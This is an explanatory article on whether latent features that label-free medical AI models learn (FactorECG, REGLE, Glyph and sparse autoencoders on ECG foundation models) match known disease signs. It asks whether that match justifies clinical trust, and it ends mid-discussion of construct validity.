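# Can disease features that medical AI finds without diagnosis labels justify trust in it?

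## What is a latent representation, and when is it clinically aligned?

Hospitals hold far more heart tracings, scans and breathing tests than doctors have time to label with diagnoses. Label-free training builds medical AI from these records without using any diagnoses. The model learns to compress each patient's measurements into a short list of numbers, called the latent representation. Each number in the list, or each direction through the space that the numbers span, is a latent axis. Some axes track known disease features, which are signs, measurements or image findings that medicine already links to a disease. Clinical alignment is measurable agreement between an axis and such a feature.

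Developers often cite this agreement as a reason to trust a model. In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) found that cardiologists already knew the ECG changes their model associated with age, sex and risk of death, and described the match as "underscoring the model's validity". Whether a match supports that conclusion depends on how the numbers arise, where diagnoses still enter the process, and what "match" means in a given study.

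### One heartbeat

The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard recording lasts ten seconds and has twelve leads, each showing this activity from a different angle. A normal beat starts with a small bump, the P wave, as the upper chambers activate. A tall, narrow spike, the QRS complex, follows as the main pumping chambers, the ventricles, activate. The broader T wave appears as the ventricles recover. Doctors measure the PR interval (from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex), the QT interval (from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave) and the width of the QRS complex, normally 80 to 100 milliseconds in adults.

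A wide QRS complex often means bundle branch block. The electrical impulse normally reaches the two ventricles through two fast pathways, the left and right bundle branches. If one branch fails to conduct, the impulse reaches the ventricle on that side through ordinary muscle, which conducts more slowly, so the complex widens. Left and right bundle branch block both widen the complex but produce different shapes in the tracing.

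Many label-free ECG models work on a single typical beat. To make one, Patlatzoglou and colleagues used software that lines up all the beats in a recording, drops the noisy ones and takes the median voltage at each instant. They kept eight leads, since the other four can be calculated from the first two. The result is a grid of 512 time points by 8 leads, or 4,096 numbers per patient. The median beat loses information about rhythm, such as an irregular pulse or an occasional odd beat. A neural network given the full ten-second recording predicted death within five years with an AUC of 0.87 (the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above one without it). A similar network given only the median beat reached 0.84.

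### From encoder to decoder

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the 4,096 numbers that describe a heartbeat into a much shorter list, 80 in the largest model of Patlatzoglou and colleagues. The decoder turns those 80 latent numbers back into 4,096. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the rebuilt beat and the original. In the simplest version, this error is the average of ‖f(x) − x‖², where x is the beat and f(x) its reconstruction. Training needs no diagnosis because it compares the output only with the original beat. Since 80 numbers cannot hold 4,096 arbitrary ones, the error can fall only if the encoder uses regularities in how heartbeats vary.

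A plain autoencoder doesn't make the 80 numbers readable, because it can place two nearly identical beats far apart in the latent space, or unrelated beats side by side. The variational autoencoder (VAE) deals with this by adding noise. For each axis, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw, z = μ + σε, where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution. Because the decoder receives a noisy position, the error stays low only if beats that are close together in the latent space also look alike.

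The version most common in ECG work is the β-VAE, whose workings Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, set out to explain. Training makes the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over all beats:

L = E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the beat and z is the list of latent numbers. For that beat, the encoder outputs q(z|x), which has one bell curve per axis, each with its own μ and σ. The decoder gives p(x|z), the probability of the original beat given a particular z. E_q(z|x) is an average over random draws of z from the encoder's curves. The first term, called the reconstruction term, rises as the rebuilt beat gets closer to the original.

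The second term compares the encoder's curves with the prior, p(z), which is the same for every patient: a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on every axis. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For these bell curves it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) per axis, summed over the axes. An axis with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every patient adds nothing to the term and carries no information about the patients. An axis that places a beat at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1 adds about 3.8 nats. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

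The developer sets β, the weight of the penalty on information carried by the latent axes. At β = 1 the model is an ordinary VAE. With a higher β, the model uses an axis only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the larger penalty. This usually leaves fewer active axes, with less overlap in what they encode, and makes reconstructions blurrier. Burgess and colleagues showed this on toy images of a single blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The model spread those two causes over four axes with β = 1, but used only two with β = 150, one for each direction of movement. Disentanglement is the degree to which each axis captures one underlying cause of variation and no other.

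Their explanation for the tidy result is a sensible hypothesis. Some causes of variation help the reconstruction more than others and should be encoded more precisely. Because the noise is set separately for each axis, the model can vary the precision only by giving each cause its own axis. The model tends to do this, but the axes it learns may still be partly arbitrary.

The same reasoning helps predict which features a label-free model will find first. When Burgess and colleagues slowly increased how much information their model could encode, it encoded a shape's position first, then its size, its outline and finally its rotation. Position came first because getting it wrong affects the most pixels. With an ECG, the model first encodes whatever changes the voltage most. Encoding a small notch that matters to a cardiologist may reduce the error less than encoding a harmless difference in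 body build that makes every spike a little taller or shorter. Patlatzoglou and colleagues found that the axes with the most information about the waveform were not necessarily the ones that helped prediction, and that even their highest-capacity model lost rare and subtle details.

They also measured how a tight budget affects reconstruction. With a target of 25 nats, their model used 18 informative axes and rebuilt beats with a median error of 0.014 millivolts. With 200 nats, it used 51 axes and the error fell to 0.007 millivolts. After they added about 2.2 million tracings from Brazil, it used 80 axes at 250 nats, with an error of 0.006 millivolts. These errors are tiny compared with a QRS spike, which is often around a millivolt tall. Yet the 25-nat model still got the height of some QRS peaks wrong, so a low median error can hide a bad fit in the part of the beat that a doctor would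 look at.

There is no agreed way to choose β. Sieliwonczyk, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants*, tried seven values between 0.1 and 10 and chose 0.25, partly by how well the model rebuilt beats and partly by inspecting pictures of what each axis did. The 0.25 is not comparable with the 150 above, because the scale of β depends on how a team measures reconstruction error.

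### What a traversal displays

To make those pictures, called traversals, the researcher holds all but one latent axis at a baseline, changes that one in steps, runs the decoder at each step and overlays the resulting beats. If the QRS complex steadily widens along the axis and little else changes, the axis appears to represent QRS width. In *External validation of an explainable electrocardiogram-only deep learning algorithm*, van de Leur, Bivona and colleagues (2026) varied the axes of their model, FactorECG, between −3 and 3. The drawn beat changes from the shape of left bundle branch block to that of right bundle branch block along the ninth axis.

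Traversals need careful interpretation. Their baseline differs between studies. Van de Leur and colleagues held the other axes at the average of their patients, whereas Burgess and colleagues started from the latent values of one real image. The range also differs, and Patlatzoglou and colleagues used −5 to 5. Under the standard normal prior, about one value in 370 lies beyond ±3 and fewer than one in a million beyond ±5, so the ends of a long traversal can show beats that no patient has. The examples in a traversal are generated by the decoder, not recorded from patients, and they do not show which axes a later prediction depends on.

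### Foundation models and sparse autoencoders

Latent representations can also come from foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then reuse for many tasks. This reuse is attractive in medicine because, as *PACE-ECG* (2026) notes, expert annotation is scarce and expensive. The review *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026) describes two label-free methods that ECG foundation models often use. In contrastive training, the model receives pairs of recordings that belong together, such as neighbouring stretches of one patient's tracing or different leads of the same beat, and learns to give them similar representations while keeping those of unrelated recordings apart. In masked training, the developer hides parts of the signal and the model learns to fill them in. *FOUND-AF* (2026) adds a variant in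 which the model predicts the representation of the hidden part instead of its raw voltages. *FOUND-AF* also lists supervised pretraining among the methods behind current ECG foundation models, so some of these models do learn from labels.

These representations are harder to interpret than a VAE's. They are larger, typically 768 numbers at each layer, and a model trained only with contrastive learning has no decoder to generate the images for a traversal. Single numbers also tend to mix unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network can store more features than it has numbers by letting features share them.

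A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo the mixing. It is a second, smaller model that works on the internal numbers of the first, which stays frozen. *CADENCE* (Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik, 2026) applies one to an ECG foundation model that cuts each lead into pieces a tenth of a second long and represents each piece as 768 numbers. The sparse autoencoder turns these 768 numbers into 8,192 features, sets all but the strongest to zero (leaving about 128 per piece, on average) and reconstructs the 768 numbers from the features that remain. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², where x is here the set of 768 numbers and x̂ its reconstruction, plus a small extra term that brings features that never activate back into use. A VAE compresses data into a short list of numbers, whereas a sparse autoencoder represents it as a very long list that is mostly zeros. Each feature corresponds to one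 direction in the space of the original 768 numbers, so it counts as a latent axis.

The unmixing seems to help. Across 16 diagnoses, the best single sparse feature for each separated patients with and without the diagnosis with a mean AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best single number in the original representation. Some of that gain may come from choosing from 8,192 candidates instead of 768.

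### Where labels enter

"Without diagnosis labels" usually describes only the stage that trains the representation, and even that stage can include diagnoses in another form. The foundation model that Duan and colleagues analyzed learned from ECG signals together with clinical or machine-written text reports, as *Sensing Cardiac Health Across Scenarios and Devices* (2025) explains. Such reports commonly name the diagnosis. A feature for left bundle branch block is less surprising in a model whose training data included that term, even if nobody entered it as a label.

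Medical knowledge can also enter training without labels. Yeung, van de Leur and colleagues (2025), in *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes*, gave errors within the QRS complex ten times the weight of errors elsewhere in the beat. This is reasonable, since the QRS complex is short and doctors care about it. It also makes the model more likely to use some of its axes for the QRS complex.

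Researchers need labels again to turn latent features into a prediction. The FactorECG team entered the model's 21 informative axes into a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for yes-or-no outcomes, and fitted it to patients whose response to a special pacemaker was known. Although the features were learned without labels, their link to pacemaker response came entirely from labels. Press summaries of such work tend to merge these two steps, and abstracts sometimes do too.

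The last point where diagnostic information can enter is the choice of which patients to include and which axes to report. This is easy to miss because such choices look routine. Gurnani, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving novel atrial fibrillation phenotypes using a tree-based artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography approach*, trained a VAE on more than 1.1 million ECGs without labels. They then used a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, to select 20,291 patients, and sorted those patients into groups without using labels.

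Researchers can also select axes more drastically. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to extract 4,285 features from foundation-model representations of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They tested every feature against 141 later diagnoses and kept the 397 that predicted at least one under a strict statistical threshold, discarding about nine in ten. This is a sound way to find disease markers, which was their aim. But because they selected the 397 for predicting disease, those features don't show that label-free features generally relate to disease.

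### Three kinds of alignment

The simplest kind of alignment is a correlation between an axis and a clinical measurement. In the work of Yeung and colleagues on about 42,000 volunteers from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, one axis correlated with the PR interval at r = 0.76 and another with QRS width at r = −0.66. The minus sign has no clinical meaning because the direction of an axis is arbitrary. Squaring −0.66 gives 0.44, so a linear fit on that axis accounts for about 44% of the variation in QRS width. Many axes correlate more weakly. Only 7 of the 20 that Sieliwonczyk and colleagues obtained correlated above 0.3 with any of eleven standard ECG measurements. Correlations alone cannot show whether the other 13 hold information that the standard measurements miss or nothing of medical interest.

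*ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) applied the same idea to sparse features in six foundation models. For each of 49 ECG measurements, the benchmark picks the feature that correlates most strongly with it in one set of patients, then tests that feature in others. The average correlation at the models' final layers ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

A representation can also correlate with a sign without containing the sign itself. One axis in the study by Yeung and colleagues correlated with heart rate at 0.71, even though a median beat leaves out the spacing between beats, which determines heart rate. The axis probably reflects something that changes with heart rate, such as the QT interval, which shortens as the heart speeds up.

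The second kind of alignment is visual, meaning that a traversal looks like a known sign. This is the evidence for the ninth axis of FactorECG, and it can reveal what a correlation would miss. Suppose the beat in the middle of such an axis is narrow and the beats at both ends are wide, one shaped like left bundle branch block and the other like right bundle branch block. The axis's correlation with QRS width could then be close to zero, even though the axis mostly captures changes in that width. The weakness is that a viewer has to judge the resemblance, and usually knows which answer would be interesting.

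In the third kind, patients with the same disease lie close together in the latent space, whether or not any single axis has a clear meaning. Duan and colleagues averaged the sparse features over all patients with a given diagnosis and compared the averages. Left and right bundle branch block were both close to the group with wide QRS complexes but much less similar to each other, as a cardiologist would expect. *Revisiting Abnormalities of Ventricular Depolarization* used 51 VAE axes to sort 42,538 ECGs into six groups, including groups of left and of right bundle branch block. The separation of left from right block is a finding, but the wide complexes in these groups are not, because the study included only ECGs with a QRS complex wider than 120 milliseconds.

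A paper can report any of the three under a phrase like "the model learned clinically meaningful features", but evidence for one does not establish the others. Patients with a disease can cluster neatly in a space where no axis means anything on its own. An axis can also track the PR interval closely while the diseases that a doctor wants to tell apart overlap in the space.

### Trust and warranted trust

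Alignment is a relation between a model's internal numbers and medical knowledge, whereas validity is the degree to which a model measures or predicts what it is said to, in the patients it is meant for. For example, a model that is said to identify people who will benefit from a pacemaker is valid to the extent that it identifies them among the people who might receive one. In principle, it could do so using axes that no cardiologist recognises. It could also have an axis for every textbook sign and still do badly, for instance because those signs are poor predictors of who benefits.

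Trust is a fact about users, and a doctor trusts a model if the doctor relies on its output, for good reasons or bad. Van de Leur and colleagues complain about opaque models "demanding blind trust from physicians". They propose traversals as a remedy because these show a doctor which features of the tracing lie behind a prediction. Their complaint is fair, but seeing a familiar shape can be enough to make a doctor trust a model before anyone has checked how well it performs.

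Trust in a model is warranted when evidence about a stated use justifies relying on the model for that use. Evidence that a model can rank patients by their risk of death, for example, does not show that it can choose a treatment for them. A hospital may rely on a model more or less than the evidence justifies. A cardiologist may trust a model more after watching a traversal turn a left bundle branch block into a right one, but that added trust is warranted only if the traversal is evidence about the patients and the decision at hand.

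## Which known disease features have models found without diagnosis labels?

The strongest cases come from ECGs, breathing tests and abdominal CT scans. In each case, researchers trained the model, then compared its latent axes with established medical signs. This comparison is stronger evidence if the researchers said in advance which match they expected, because some match will usually turn up among many axes. It is also stronger if they checked the match in patients whose data was not used to build the model.

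### FactorECG

Before VAEs reached ECG research, developers usually explained a neural network's output with a heatmap, which colours the part of the tracing that influenced the result. A heatmap can highlight the QRS complex without showing whether its height, width or shape mattered, so viewers tend to assume it was the feature they expected. *Inherently explainable deep neural network-based interpretation of electrocardiograms using variational auto-encoders* (van de Leur, Bos and colleagues, 2022) raised this objection and offered FactorECG as an alternative.

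They trained a β-VAE with 32 latent axes on 1,144,331 median beats recorded between 1991 and 2020 from 251,473 patients of the University Medical Center Utrecht. After inspecting the traversals, they concluded that 21 axes were needed to rebuild the beat and that the other 11 held no significant information.

Next they correlated the axes with measurements that ECG machines compute automatically. Axis 10 followed heart rate closely (r = 0.96). For the PR interval, the QT interval and QRS width, the best correlations were between 0.47 and 0.62 in absolute value. Moving along axis 10 changes the QT interval and brings the T wave of the previous beat into view, both of which are clues to heart rate in a single beat.

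Other traversals resembled signs that cardiologists recognise by eye. Three axes change the size of the P wave, which disappears in atrial fibrillation. Two show ST elevation, a raised stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave that can signal a heart attack. But axes and signs do not match one to one. Bundle branch block involves three axes, one of which also describes how the ventricles recover after a beat. The Wolff–Parkinson–White pattern, in which an extra pathway activates the ventricles too early, appears only when two axes are combined.

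The team had hypothesised that a few underlying factors could explain an ECG, but they interpreted each axis only after training. They compared the axes with standard measurements and common diagnoses, which gave them less freedom to choose comparisons that favoured the model.

They also tested whether the 21 numbers kept enough information to be useful. For common ECG diagnoses, formulas fitted to these numbers reached a mean AUC of 0.94 on 965 recordings that a panel of five specialists had annotated. A conventional neural network trained directly on the beats reached 0.96, and the rule-based software then in clinical use reached 0.73. Predictions based on the 21 numbers were also about as accurate as the conventional network's for detecting a badly weakened heart (0.90 against 0.91) and for predicting death within a year (0.76 against 0.75). All the test patients came from the Utrecht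 hospital. Patlatzoglou and colleagues later studied the trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

The model was worst at rebuilding beats in some of the most urgent recordings. The correlation between original and rebuilt beats averaged 0.90, but it was 0.62 to 0.70 for suspected heart attacks with ST elevation and for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm. Van de Leur and colleagues put this down to the rarity of these conditions, since label-free training gives uncommon abnormalities no extra weight. The model also rebuilt some QRS peaks at the wrong height. That probably explains why it was worse than the conventional network at diagnosing a thickened left ventricle and low QRS voltage, because height matters for both.

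ST elevation, a known sign of a heart attack, was among the main predictors of a low ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat). The link makes medical sense because a heart attack can weaken the heart. But patients having a heart attack are in large hospitals, and a screening programme for the general population would see almost none of them. A model that relies on ST elevation could therefore do worse in screening than its hospital results suggest.

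### Who benefits from a resynchronization pacemaker?

FactorECG's developers then applied it to a treatment decision. Cardiac resynchronization therapy (CRT) uses a pacemaker that stimulates both ventricles so they contract together. It can help people with heart failure whose left ventricle activates late, but many recipients do not improve. Guidelines select patients mainly by QRS width and left bundle branch block, because later analyses of several large trials found that patients with the block benefited most.

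The block is a less reliable criterion than it sounds. *Quest for the ideal assessment of electrical ventricular dyssynchrony* (Nguyên, Vernooy and Prinzen, 2024) compares four definitions of it and describes a study in which four cardiologists who specialise in such devices looked for the block in the same 100 ECGs. Their agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

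In *Electrocardiogram-based deep learning improves outcome prediction following cardiac resynchronization therapy*, Wouters, van de Leur and colleagues (2022) applied FactorECG to 1,306 Dutch CRT patients and compared it with the guideline criteria. A formula based on the 21 axes predicted non-response to CRT with a C-statistic (AUC) of 0.69.

In January 2026, van de Leur and colleagues published a test of the approach on 161 patients at the University of Virginia. All had an ejection fraction of 35% or less and a QRS complex wider than 120 milliseconds. The team counted a patient as a responder if, six months after the operation, the left ventricle held at least 15% less blood at the end of a contraction. Seventy-one patients (44%) did not respond.

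This test used a retrained version of the 2022 model, which could read only median beats from GE Healthcare's MUSE system. The developers wrote their own software to make median beats and retrained the VAE with the same procedure, without using the Virginia data. They report that the new version performed as well as the old one. Retraining also appears to have rearranged the axes. Axis 9 mainly described ventricular recovery in the 2022 model, but in the new one it runs from left to right bundle branch block. Researchers therefore have to work out what every axis means again each time they retrain.

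The Dutch formula, with its weights unchanged, had a C-statistic of 0.67 in Virginia (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.76). This means it gives a random non-responder a higher risk than a random responder about two times in three. The Dutch figure was 0.69, so the formula ranked patients about as well in Virginia as in the Netherlands. The American Heart Association's criterion for left bundle branch block had a C-statistic of 0.51, about the same as chance.

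However, the comparison favors the model. In Virginia, 140 of the 161 patients (87%) met the criterion, compared with 13% of the Dutch patients, so it could separate few of the Virginia patients. For a yes-or-no sign, the C-statistic is the average of the share of non-responders the sign correctly flags and the share of responders it correctly clears. Even if all 21 patients without the block had been among the 71 non-responders, the result would have been (21/71 + 1)/2, or about 0.65, too low to match the model. The gap between 87% and 13% is odd, because the median QRS width was almost the same in both groups (156 and 158 milliseconds). Cardiologists agree poorly on the sign, so the two teams may have read it differently.

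A model can rank patients well and still give misleading percentages. The calibration slope measures one form of this error by comparing the spread of predicted risks with actual outcomes. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme. The slope in Virginia was 0.64. Ignoring a small overall offset, a predicted 80% risk of non-response corresponds to a real risk of about 71%, and a predicted 20% to about 29%. A doctor who took the percentages literally would be too confident about both the best and the worst candidates.

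The prediction relied most on axis 9. When the team refitted the formula to the Virginia patients, each one-unit increase along this axis multiplied the odds of the outcome by 1.40. The other two selected axes had odds ratios of only 1.06 and 1.05, neither distinguishable from no effect. Since most of these patients already met the criterion for left bundle branch block, much of axis 9's predictive value probably came from differences among patients whom that yes-or-no criterion puts in the same group.

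This is the best-tested match in the ECG work. The medical link was already known from the trials, the same axis had dominated in the Dutch data, and it mattered again in new patients. The evidence is still thin. Van de Leur and colleagues treat everything beyond the fixed-formula test as exploratory, including the refitted results. Refitting raised the C-statistic to 0.74, and adding two heart MRI measurements raised it to 0.79, but the team fitted and assessed those versions on the same 161 people. The fixed-formula test measured heart size after six months but not survival.

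### Heart measurements and genes

Two studies published in 2025 examined ECG axes in UK Biobank volunteers, who also provided DNA and, in many cases, heart MRI scans. Yeung and colleagues adjusted the trained 2022 model to about 42,000 of these volunteers. The same axes again matched the same measurements.

| Measurement | Axis | Correlation in Utrecht patients | Correlation in UK Biobank volunteers |
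|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 10 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| PR interval | 8 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| QT interval | 30 | −0.52 | −0.70 |
| QRS width | 25 | −0.47 | −0.66 |

This confirmation is weaker than it looks because the second model's axes came from the first. Sieliwonczyk and colleagues provide a better check. They trained a separate VAE on more than a million beats from a Boston hospital, using different software to make the median beats, and then applied it to UK Biobank volunteers. One of its 20 axes correlated with the PR interval at 0.77 and another with the QT interval at 0.78. Both groups used the same general type of model and the same type of input, but neither labeled the PR interval for its model.

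Yeung and colleagues also tested how well the ECG axes predict MRI measures of the heart. Together with age and sex, the 32 axes accounted for 49% of the variation in the mass of the left ventricle and 47% of the variation in the thickness of its wall. Age and sex explain part of that, but formulas using standard ECG measurements did worse on every MRI measure. The axes, age and sex accounted for only 14% of the variation in ejection fraction, which is surprising given the AUC of 0.90 for detecting a low ejection fraction in Utrecht. A likely reason is that few volunteers have a badly weakened heart, and small differences within the normal range have little effect on an ECG.

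The Boston team tested a wider range of traits. They fitted one set of formulas to predict traits from the latent axes and another to predict them from standard ECG measurements, then compared the two sets in people whose data had not been used to fit them. The axes did better for 76% of the 626 diagnoses that both sets could predict to some degree, but that comparison used 20 axes and little more than heart rate, QRS width and the PR and QT intervals as standard measurements. In the UK Biobank, with eleven standard measurements and a different set of traits, the axes did better for only 58%. Their advantage was clearest for heart ultrasound, where they did better for 35 of 38 traits, especially those describing the aortic valve and the passage through which blood leaves the left ventricle.

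Both teams then looked for genes. A genome-wide association study tests a very large number of DNA variants, one by one, for a statistical link with a trait, and a stretch of DNA that shows a link is called a locus. If an axis reflects how the heart works, some of its loci should lie near genes already known to affect the heart.

Yeung and colleagues found 164 genetic loci in their main analysis, and earlier research had linked 141 of them to the ECG. Sieliwonczyk and colleagues found 65 loci, including 27 that did not appear when they ran the same analysis on standard ECG measurements. They also found that rare variants in *SCN5A*, a gene long known to affect the heart's electrical activity, were associated with the axis that follows the PR interval. Rare variants in *MYBPC3*, an established cause of inherited heart muscle disease, were associated with another axis. Neither team predicted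 which gene would be associated with which axis.

Checks in other groups of people were more limited. Yeung and colleagues had no independent group in which to repeat their genetic findings, but they analysed the genetics of diseases in 446,014 UK Biobank participants without ECGs. They found that the axis for QRS width shared much of its genetic background with bundle branch block (a genetic correlation of −0.69). The Boston team took 46 candidate loci with no earlier link to the ECG and tested them in 18,987 volunteers whose data arrived after the main analysis. Six replicated, compared with about one expected by chance, so some of the six are probably real. The other 40 remain unconfirmed.

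Genetic agreement does not always help identify what an axis represents. As a control, Sieliwonczyk and colleagues measured each axis's genetic correlation with age, which genes do not determine. Only 2 of the 20 axes had a correlation above 0.3, compared with all 220 pairings of an axis with a standard ECG measurement. This links the axes to the heart's electrical activity in general, but because every pairing exceeded 0.3, that threshold cannot show which axis matches which sign.

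After Yeung and colleagues put all 32 FactorECG axes on the same scale, the 11 that had seemed empty accounted for 73 of the 164 genetic loci. An axis can thus carry biological information even if it changes the drawn beat so little that a traversal appears flat.

### Breathing curves

In a breathing test called spirometry, a person breathes out as hard and as long as possible while a device records the flow of air. Doctors usually reduce the resulting curve to a few measures, including the total volume of air (FVC), the volume in the first second, the ratio of first-second volume to FVC, and the peak flow. A low ratio suggests blocked airways, as in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

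Yun, Cosentino and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised representation learning on high-dimensional clinical data improves genomic discovery and prediction*, trained a VAE called REGLE on the curves of 259,692 UK Biobank participants. They gave it five axes because there are five common expert measures, so comparison with those measures was part of the design. One axis closely tracked FVC (r = 0.96). Each standard deviation increase on that axis was associated with a 32% lower hazard of death during follow-up, after adjustment for age and sex. Because the axis is so close to FVC, this association largely reflects lung volume.

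In a second version of the model, the decoder received the five expert measures directly, along with two latent axes. The encoder could therefore reduce the error only by recording information missing from those measures. As intended, neither axis correlated above 0.3 with any of the five.

One of the two represents what lung specialists call coving, a shape of the curve that indicates obstructed airways and that the standard numbers describe poorly. The match is striking because the model had been steered away from the usual measures and found another sign that specialists already knew. The team identified coving after training by looking at the shape of the curve, so the match is visual and was not predicted.

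REGLE produced much the same axes each time it was trained from a different random starting point, apart from their order and their plus or minus signs. With only five axes and a simple curve, it seems to produce a stable description of the data.

The main test was genetic. Analysis of the five axes identified 575 loci, 89% of which were already known to affect lung function. Analysis of the five expert measures identified 613, 95% of them known, and adding the two extra axes to those measures raised the total to 659. The axes recovered much of the known genetics of the lungs and added to what the expert measures found, but identified fewer loci on their own. Some of the overlap with known loci was expected because the largest earlier study had included UK Biobank participants. Yun and colleagues repeated the comparison with those participants removed from the earlier study, and their method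 kept its advantage in finding new loci.

REGLE reproduced less of the known genetics when the team applied it to pulse curves, which show changes in blood volume measured with infrared light. Five axes led to 90 loci, and only 44% of these had a known link to the heart and circulation. The rest may be discoveries, and such curves had been studied less, but the low share of known loci gives less support to the claim that the axes match established medicine.

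To test the lung results in other people, the team built genetic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many DNA variants. They derived a score for each axis, then used patients with known diagnoses to weight the scores for asthma or COPD, which took as few as 100 cases. The combined scores generally predicted disease better than scores built from the expert measures, in 110,722 other UK Biobank participants and in four separate collections of patients and volunteers. The improvement was less consistent among African American participants in one of these collections, and the model had trained only on people of European ancestry.

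The team applied the genetic scores to the new groups but did not run the VAE on breathing curves from elsewhere. They caution that the axes may not work well on other datasets. *Applying multimodal AI to physiological waveforms improves genetic prediction of cardiovascular traits* later extended the input beyond breathing curves, using a single VAE to compress an ECG lead, a pulse curve and a breathing curve into 15 numbers.

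### Scans, reports and blood tests

The largest search of this kind is Glyph, which looks for disease markers in abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. Holland and colleagues used a separate, unmodified foundation model for each type of data and trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's output, using data from 14,652 patients at one site. Of the resulting 4,285 features, 343 came from scans, 3,315 from reports and 627 from laboratory results.

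Sparse features don't come with names, so Holland and colleagues used an automated procedure that proposes a description for each one by contrasting patients. For some features, people also looked at the scans. Several descriptions had to combine distinct findings, such as fluid in the abdomen and fluid around the lungs. The team acknowledges that such a description may not capture a feature's precise clinical meaning.

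Of 604,185 possible pairings of a feature with one of the 141 diagnoses, 4,463 passed the team's strict statistical threshold. All the diagnoses were made one to four years after the scan. The team then checked these associations in three further groups, totalling 26,976 patients, without changing the list, the models or the autoencoders. In new patients from the original site, 69% of the associations recurred. At a second site, which had more patients and so more statistical power, 74% did. At a third site, in another state, 55% of the associations from scans and reports recurred. Too few patients there had laboratory results to test the rest.

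Many of the recurring associations are already well established in medicine. Each odds ratio below is the factor by which the odds of the later diagnosis rise with each standard deviation increase in the feature.

| Feature | Source | Later diagnosis | Odds ratio, range across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver cirrhosis with enlarged veins | Reports | Primary liver cancer | 1.64–2.55 |
| Liver cirrhosis with enlarged veins | Reports | High pressure in the liver's main vein | 2.19–3.57 |
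| Build-up of waste products in the blood | Laboratory | Start of dialysis | 2.04–3.21 |
| Calcium in the heart's arteries or valves | Reports | Heart attack | 1.25–1.70 |

Both cirrhosis associations recurred in every group, and therefore at all three sites. Here the team had planned the replication but not the agreement with medical knowledge, since it selected the associations statistically and then looked up which ones doctors already knew.

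A rediscovery is less surprising when the model's data already contained the sign. The cirrhosis feature comes from radiology reports, where a radiologist had usually already described the damaged liver. The feature for waste products comes from laboratory results that include the level of urea in the blood, which is almost the sign itself. The scan features are more impressive, but the CT model was a vision–language model, which learns from images and text together, so it may have learned diagnoses from the text.

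The scan features captured information that the reports lacked. Scan features for calcium and fatty deposits in the arteries predicted 23 of 28 heart and circulation diagnoses, while the equivalent report features predicted 19. At the third site, 93% of the scan-based associations recurred, compared with 71% of the report-based ones. Nearly half of the scan features that predicted disease corresponded to findings that radiologists did not consistently write down.

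Glyph also missed some patterns that doctors would expect. Its features for abnormal cholesterol were not major predictors of heart disease, perhaps because many patients were taking statins. No single feature specifically represented protein in the urine, a standard measure of kidney disease. A feature for cancer that had spread predicted 32 later diagnoses at the first site, but none of those associations recurred at the third. Holland and colleagues suspect that the hospitals recorded diagnoses differently.

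Many of the associations reflected general illness. When the team adjusted each one for age, sex, smoking and other patient characteristics, and for up to ten related features, only 27% remained at the first site. The feature for fluid in the abdomen lost 54 of its 68 associations. Such fluid often accompanies cirrhosis, which raises the risk of liver cancer, so it can predict the cancer without contributing to it. The cirrhosis feature kept six of its nine associations with liver disease.

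The feature with the most associations, which comes from CT scans, has no settled medical name. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, across every group of diseases in the study. Most of these associations recurred at the other sites, and 52 remained after adjustment. Holland and colleagues call it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern" because it involves the liver and bile ducts. It is more common in people who have had their gallbladder removed, but neither that operation nor known liver disease fully explained what it predicted.

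## Why would agreement found without labels be evidence of validity?

ECG researchers have argued from recognisable features to sound ones since at least 2020. *Electrocardiogram Generation and Feature Extraction Using a Variational Autoencoder* (2020) calls for interpretable features because interpretability "means the adequacy of the features to the real-world problem". In *Comparison of Autoencoder Encodings for ECG Representation in Downstream Prediction Tasks* (2024), the finding that 30 latent numbers predict QRS measurements well is part of the case for using them in place of the raw signal. Written out in full, the reasoning is:

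1. Nobody told the model any patient's diagnosis.
2. The model's latent axes match disease features that medicine established independently.
3. Such a match would be surprising if the model had learned only noise or artefacts.
4. The match therefore raises confidence that the model captures disease.

The argument is inductive, so its premises, if true, make the conclusion more likely but don't establish how much more likely. Its strength depends mostly on whether the agreement is independent and surprising. Psychologists worked out what independent agreement requires when they had to validate tests of traits that nobody can observe directly. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether agreement is stronger evidence when it is surprising.

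### Validating a measure without a gold standard

Psychologists cannot check the scores from an anxiety test against a gold standard, because nobody can directly observe a person's true level of anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed another way to validate such a test. They call the attribute behind the scores a construct, and define it by a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect it to other attributes and to things people can observe. Researchers derive predictions from the network and check them.

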